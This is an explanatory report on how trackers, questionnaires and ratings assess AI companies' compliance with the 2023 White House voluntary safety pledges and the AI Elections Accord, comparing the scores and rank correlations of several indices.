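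Some of the wording on Anthropic's page is too vague to prove much. Anthropic introduces its list of nine ways to assess risks, including red-teaming, with "we may employ the following techniques", so readers can't tell which techniques it used on any particular model.

Old versions of a company's progress page can be more informative than the current one, and Anthropic keeps archived copies of its page for each half-year since January 2025. In August 2025 it was "in the process of adopting" measures to keep child sexual abuse material out of its training data. By July 2026 it was applying filters to some of its datasets. A reader needs both versions to see that the work had progressed but was unfinished.

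### Asking the companies directly

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, rated companies on a different agreement, the AI Elections Accord, based on the companies' own answers. Twenty-seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the accord at a security conference in Munich in February 2024 and made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections.

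The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three sets of answers from companies: replies to a May 2024 letter from Senator Mark Warner, progress updates invited on the accord's website for September, and replies to an email the Brennan Center sent all 27 companies in December. It rates each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and gives every company the best rating it earned across the three.

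The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assumed that companies answered in good faith and did not check whether their answers were true. It rated a commitment as met only if the company described specific actions covering most of the examples in the accord. It was stricter where the accord used binding language and more lenient where the accord only suggested what a company might do, a distinction that the rubric study does not apply consistently. It marked commitments that did not fit a company's products as not applicable, where the rubric study would have given default points.

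Even with these generous rules, the results were patchy. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Six companies used all three: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% were given because a company had submitted no report, and the rest because a report left out a commitment. Like a zero in the rubric study, the rating therefore does not distinguish companies that did not act from those that did not report what they had done.

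Ratings also depended on how thoroughly a company described its work. Google's progress update mentioned only general support for media literacy, so the researchers rated its commitment to public education as partly met. Its reply to Warner described election information panels and a €25 million investment, and the researchers gave the same commitment the top rating.

The method may also hide differences between companies. In the Brennan Center's combined ratings, Adobe and Anthropic each met four commitments, partly met three and failed one. Amazon met five, partly met one and failed two. If a partly met commitment counts as half, all three companies score 5.5 out of 8, or 69%. In the rubric study, Adobe scores 37%, Anthropic 80% and Amazon 67%. The method is only part of the explanation. Much of the accord is about marking AI-made content, so it suits Adobe better than the White House pledges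 do.

### The unrated answers on the White House pledges

In December, the Brennan Center emailed Amazon and Google to ask about the White House pledges as well as the accord. It told Amazon that it would analyse progress on both agreements, but its February analysis rates only the accord. It also published the replies, which show how companies respond to a broad request for a progress statement.

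The email asked companies to address each numbered commitment, but Amazon (2025) replied with a general statement covering red-teaming, partnerships and provenance. The statement described security features for customers' data but did not mention protecting Amazon's own model weights. It also said that other companies had helped Amazon develop red-teaming methods for risks such as CBRN. This is relevant to the rubric study, whose scorers had given Amazon no point for external red-teaming.

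Google went through the pledges in order in its reply, but did not always address them. Under information sharing, it listed five activities, including a public research programme and a safety benchmark. None clearly involved sharing private information about risks with a company or government, which is much the same problem as with Meta's claim. Under model weights, Google wrote that it stores its models in its own infrastructure, where it can apply its security framework. It did not mention limits on staff access or insider threats, although the pledge heading it had copied out names insider threats.

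Trackers can get better answers by asking narrower questions. Transformer, for example, got Meta to confirm that it did not specifically test for self-replication, which a company would be unlikely to volunteer in a general statement about its progress.

### What each method can detect

| Situation | Tracker | One-off rubric | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company deletes a promise from its website | Visible if someone is watching | Not visible after the cut-off date | Visible only if someone asks about it |
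| A programme leaves out what the pledge was meant to cover | Visible to a careful reader | Depends on the criterion and the documents | Unlikely to come up without a specific question |
| A company does nothing and publishes nothing | Easy to overlook | Scored as zero | Appears as a missing or incomplete answer |
| A company acts but publishes nothing | Usually not visible | Scored as zero | Visible if the company chooses to reveal it |
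| A company stops doing something it once did | Visible while the tracker is maintained | Visible only if scorers repeat the study | Visible only if someone asks again |

The deletion at Anthropic shows the value of continuous monitoring. The rubric study's evidence ended in December 2024, so a change in March 2025 could not affect its scores. A questionnaire sent that spring would probably have brought the same assurance that Clark gave, without revealing the deletion. But removing a page does not in itself break a commitment, and the Midas Project's discovery did not show any change in how Anthropic tested or protected its models.

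OpenAI's bug bounty is a better test of whether a method can detect a broken promise. Stein-Perlman noticed that the bounty's terms excluded most problems with models, but the rubric study's scorers missed this. Scorers using a rubric can also read a bounty's terms, but people making 480 decisions have less time for each than someone pursuing a single complaint.

The rubric's advantage is that it gives a score and a reason for every signatory on every indicator, including companies such as Palantir and Scale AI that get little attention from watchdogs. A tracker run by one person tends to follow the largest developers, and updates stop when that person moves on.

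Questionnaires and rubrics can also give different impressions of the same companies. Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's 2024 survey of the seven July signatories, which found good evidence of red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. Their own scores for those seven companies fit this only partly:

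| Pledge | Heikkilä's survey | Rubric study, seven July signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | More evidence | 100% |
| Red-teaming | More evidence | 57% |
| Public reporting | Less evidence | 76% |
| Information sharing | Less evidence | 75% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | Less evidence | 71% |

Red-teaming has the lowest score of the five, although it was one of the areas where companies did well in the survey. Companies may find it easier to tell a journalist that they red-team their models than to document that they covered every risk on the White House's list. The scores also depend on how strict the criteria are, so they do not prove the survey wrong.

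Apart from the rubric study, nobody appears to have scored all eight pledges. Jones scored one, Heikkilä gave no scores, and the Brennan Center collected answers about the pledges without rating them. Now that Stein-Perlman has stopped updating AI Lab Watch, no maintained tracker seems to follow all sixteen companies on the 2023 pledges.

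## How the scores compare with other ratings of AI companies

Three other projects have since rated some of the same companies. Two rank them in roughly the same order as the rubric study. The third measures only how much companies disclose. Its order is very different, with IBM far ahead and OpenAI fifth of the six companies that appear in both ratings.

### What each rating measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly nine companies develop and deploy advanced AI. It covers six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected the evidence, including answers to a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best from A to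 F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan and colleagues, scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. About a third of its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself and how people use it. The researchers asked companies to submit their own transparency reports, and compiled the information themselves for the six that didn't submit one, including Anthropic.

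The third rating comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored a single document from each company, the safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%.

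| | Rubric study | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 pledges | Adequacy of safety practices | Information published | Written safety frameworks |
| Items | 30 indicators | 37 indicators | 100 indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Evidence | Mostly companies' own publications | Public documents, news reports, test results, company survey | Company reports and public documents | The frameworks alone |
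| Scorers | The study's four authors | Seven outside experts | The Index team | SaferAI researchers |
| Date | Evidence to 31 December 2024 | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | Published December 2025 | Published December 2025 |
| Signatories covered | 16 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

None of the three newer ratings measures compliance with the White House pledges, though the AI Safety Index has indicators for other voluntary agreements, such as the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so some of its 2025 scores may be out of date.

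### The scores side by side

Nine of the sixteen signatories appear in at least one of the newer ratings. The Transparency Index column shows each company's rank among the six signatories that the index covers.

| Company | Rubric study | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) | 5th | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) | 2nd | 34% |
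| Google | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) | 3rd | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | – | – | 18% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | – | 4th | 18% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) | 6th | 21% |
| IBM | 53.3% | – | 1st (95 out of 100) | – |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | – | – | 16% |
| Cohere | 43.3% | – | – | 8% |

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI rate Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, instead of Google as a whole. On the Transparency Index, the five companies that rank below IBM have an average score of about 38 out of 100.

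The AI Safety Index gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in one passage of text. The C is probably right, because the institute seems to round down. It gives xAI an F for a score of 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C.

### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks (d), square it, add up the squares and use this formula, where n is the number of companies:

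rank agreement = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here is the calculation for the rubric study and SaferAI. Tied companies share the average of the places they occupy.

| Company | Rank in rubric study | Rank in SaferAI | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
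| Meta | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Nvidia | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 11.5 |

rank agreement = 1 − (6 × 11.5) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.86

Ties make this formula inexact by at most 0.02 for any pair below. The pairs that do not involve the rubric study include companies that never signed the pledges, such as xAI.

| Pair of ratings | Companies in common | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
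| Rubric study and SaferAI | 8 | 0.86 |
| Rubric study and AI Safety Index | 4 | 0.80 |
| Rubric study and Transparency Index | 6 | −0.24 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 8 | 0.79 |
| Transparency Index and SaferAI | 6 | 0.54 |

These figures are less precise than they look. A random ranking of the four companies would match the rubric study as well as the AI Safety Index does one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible rankings have an agreement of 0.80 or better. OpenAI also leads Anthropic by only one point in the rubric study, and if the two swapped places, the agreement with the AI Safety Index would be perfect.

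The agreement of 0.86 is stronger evidence, since two unrelated rankings of eight companies would match this closely well under 1% of the time. But it depends partly on Nvidia and Cohere, which come last in both ratings. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum alone, the agreement is 0.67.

The ratings also share some evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though the Institute's own experts chose the grades. The 0.90 correlation between the two ratings is therefore less impressive than it would be if the two organizations had worked separately.

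Two ratings can disagree because they measure different things, set different pass marks, use evidence from different dates, or cover different companies. Differences in what they measure explain most of the large disagreements about individual companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in all three newer ratings but one point behind in Wang and colleagues' scores. There, OpenAI earned four points that Anthropic missed, for limiting access to model weights, advancing privacy, working on society's greatest challenges, and supporting education and training. Anthropic earned three that OpenAI missed, for detecting insider threats and for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

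Two of OpenAI's four points come from the eighth pledge, and none of the newer ratings gives credit for that kind of work. Without that pledge, Anthropic would lead the rubric study with 24 points out of 27, to OpenAI's 23.

The two companies are furthest apart on the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others where OpenAI did not. OpenAI did better on only two indicators, its policy on keeping and deleting data and its AI bug bounty. The bug bounty is a good example of how disclosure differs from substance, because Anthropic's invite-only bounty pays for jailbreaks and OpenAI's public one does not.

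Anthropic and OpenAI are only one percentage point apart overall in SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI did better on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic did better on governance, scoring 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Anthropic was also the only one of the twelve companies to describe in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer. The AI Safety Index also rates Anthropic higher on governance, with a B to OpenAI's C. Its experts objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

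In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI scored with a substantially changed version. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts wrote that the retreat from this commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", because Anthropic would now only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B−.

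The change would not affect Anthropic's total if the scorers repeated the rubric study today, because none of the eight pledges is a promise to pause.

### IBM

Of the six companies in both ratings, IBM scores highest on the Transparency Index and lowest in the rubric study. Without IBM, the agreement between the two ratings rises from −0.24 to 0.33.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. Wan and colleagues report that IBM disclosed information on six indicators where no other company did. Companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies in this group earned about five times as many points on average as the others on the indicators about what goes into a model. Business customers presumably want to know where the training data came from before they build on a model.

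The White House pledges require companies to red-team their models, secure model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws, but not to disclose their training data or computing power. IBM earned none of the eight points for those three pledges.

IBM earned six of seven points on public reporting, more than OpenAI or Meta. Public reporting is the pledge closest to the subject of the Transparency Index, and if the comparison uses only that pledge, the rank agreement between the two ratings rises to about 0.8. The exact number means little because there are many ties among those six companies, but the two projects seem to agree fairly well when they measure the same thing. Differences between research teams probably don't explain IBM's results, since Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects.

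IBM may also have benefited from being invited to submit a report that addressed the Index's questions directly. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Wang and colleagues did not invite such reports, in which IBM could have clarified how it protects its own model weights.

### Meta and Google

Meta ranks joint fifth in the rubric study among the eight companies that SaferAI also rated, but third in SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI gives credit for promises about the future, while the rubric study gave Meta no credit for statements of this kind about protecting its model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company, because its framework describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta also makes detailed commitments to monitor models after release.

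Google DeepMind scored one percentage point lower than Meta overall, partly because its framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". This gap is too small to show that Meta's framework is better. But the AI Safety Index and the tracker AI Lab Watch both put Google clearly ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit written commitments. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch also consider evidence such as published safety research.

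Meta does worst on the Transparency Index, where its score fell by 29 points, or about half, between 2024 and 2025. Meta rose from sixth to fourth on the AI Safety Index between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework and bug bounties that now cover catastrophic risks.

Google's results differ most on governance. The rubric study gave Google the point for empowering trust and safety teams because it reviews products before launch, but SaferAI's ratings gave it 11% for governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve companies. The experts for the AI Safety Index similarly found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement, a power that a team reviewing products may not have.

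### Pass marks, dates and missing companies

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all four ratings. Their average score is lower in SaferAI's ratings (27%) than in the rubric study (77%), mostly because SaferAI's standard is much harder to meet.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every item would score 54% on SaferAI's criteria (51% in another part of the paper, which uses a lower figure for risk analysis). A company that did the same in the rubric study would score 97%, because at least one company earned the point on 29 of the 30 indicators. SaferAI's standard is therefore further above what companies already do.

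When a rating was made can matter as much as what it measures. Five signatories appear in both the 2023 and 2025 editions of the Transparency Index. Their order was Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon in 2023 and Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta in 2025. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.7, so the Index's 2025 ranking differs more from its 2023 ranking than from the rubric study's. Some of the change comes from new indicators and stricter requirements in 2025, which also make it hard to say how much of the fall in the average score, from 58 to 41, was due to companies becoming more secretive.

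The AI Safety Index uses evidence 17 months newer than the rubric study's. The Future of Life Institute says that in that time, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

The choice of companies can also hide a disagreement between ratings. The AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index agree quite well, at 0.79, but the AI Safety Index does not cover IBM, the company most likely to have lowered their agreement.

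Seven signatories appear in none of the three newer ratings: Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. All of them scored 50% or less in the rubric study, so the newer ratings provide no check on most of its low scores, including Apple's last place. The order near the bottom may depend heavily on what a rating measures. Stability AI and Inflection both scored 11 points in the rubric study, but in the older 2023 Transparency Index, Stability AI was well above average and Inflection well below.

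### Earlier scoring against government texts

Before the rubric study, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored AI companies against the draft EU AI Act in 2023 and used the results to recommend changes to both the law and the companies' practices. In October 2023, the British government published 42 recommended safety practices, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared them with the policies of six signatories. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one if it might have met it and none if it failed. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The rank agreement between these scores and the rubric study's is 0.63. OpenAI placed lower than in the rubric study mainly because it had not yet published its policy for managing the risks of more capable models, which the White House pledges do not require.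 Many of the points Meta lost were for securing model weights and preventing misuse, partly because it publishes its models. All six companies met the recommendation to conduct safety research, and the reviewers suggested that its wording might be too vague, which is also a problem with the seventh White House pledge.

### Kept promises and poor safety grades

OpenAI received 83% in the rubric study and a C on the AI Safety Index. Both results can be right, because a company can keep all its promises and still not do enough to make its models safe.

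Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both earned full marks for red-teaming in the rubric study, but only a C+ for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute's experts. The experts noted that no company had run human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, on its flagship model. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed either. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. None of this breaks the first pledge, which requires outside red-teaming for major public releases but does not mention uplift trials, audits or use inside the company.

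Much of the AI Safety Index covers subjects that the pledges leave out. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, the grade Anthropic and OpenAI each got, because the experts found no credible plan for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities. No company promised the White House such a plan. The pledges also contain nothing on whistleblower protection or limits on military use, both of which affected grades on the Index.

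Unlike the rubric study, the Future of Life Institute also counts harmful conduct against a company. One of the institute's experts called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. Meta earned the rubric study's point for protecting children through partnerships. These may satisfy such a vague promise, but they do not show that children are safe on Meta's platforms.

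The AI Safety Index has its own weaknesses as a measure of safety. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reasonably decline either and still be careful with its models.

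The AI Safety Index also does not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies disclose too little about it. A company with badly protected weights could therefore get the same grade as one with excellent security. In the rubric study, ten companies received none of the three points for weight security because they disclosed too little.
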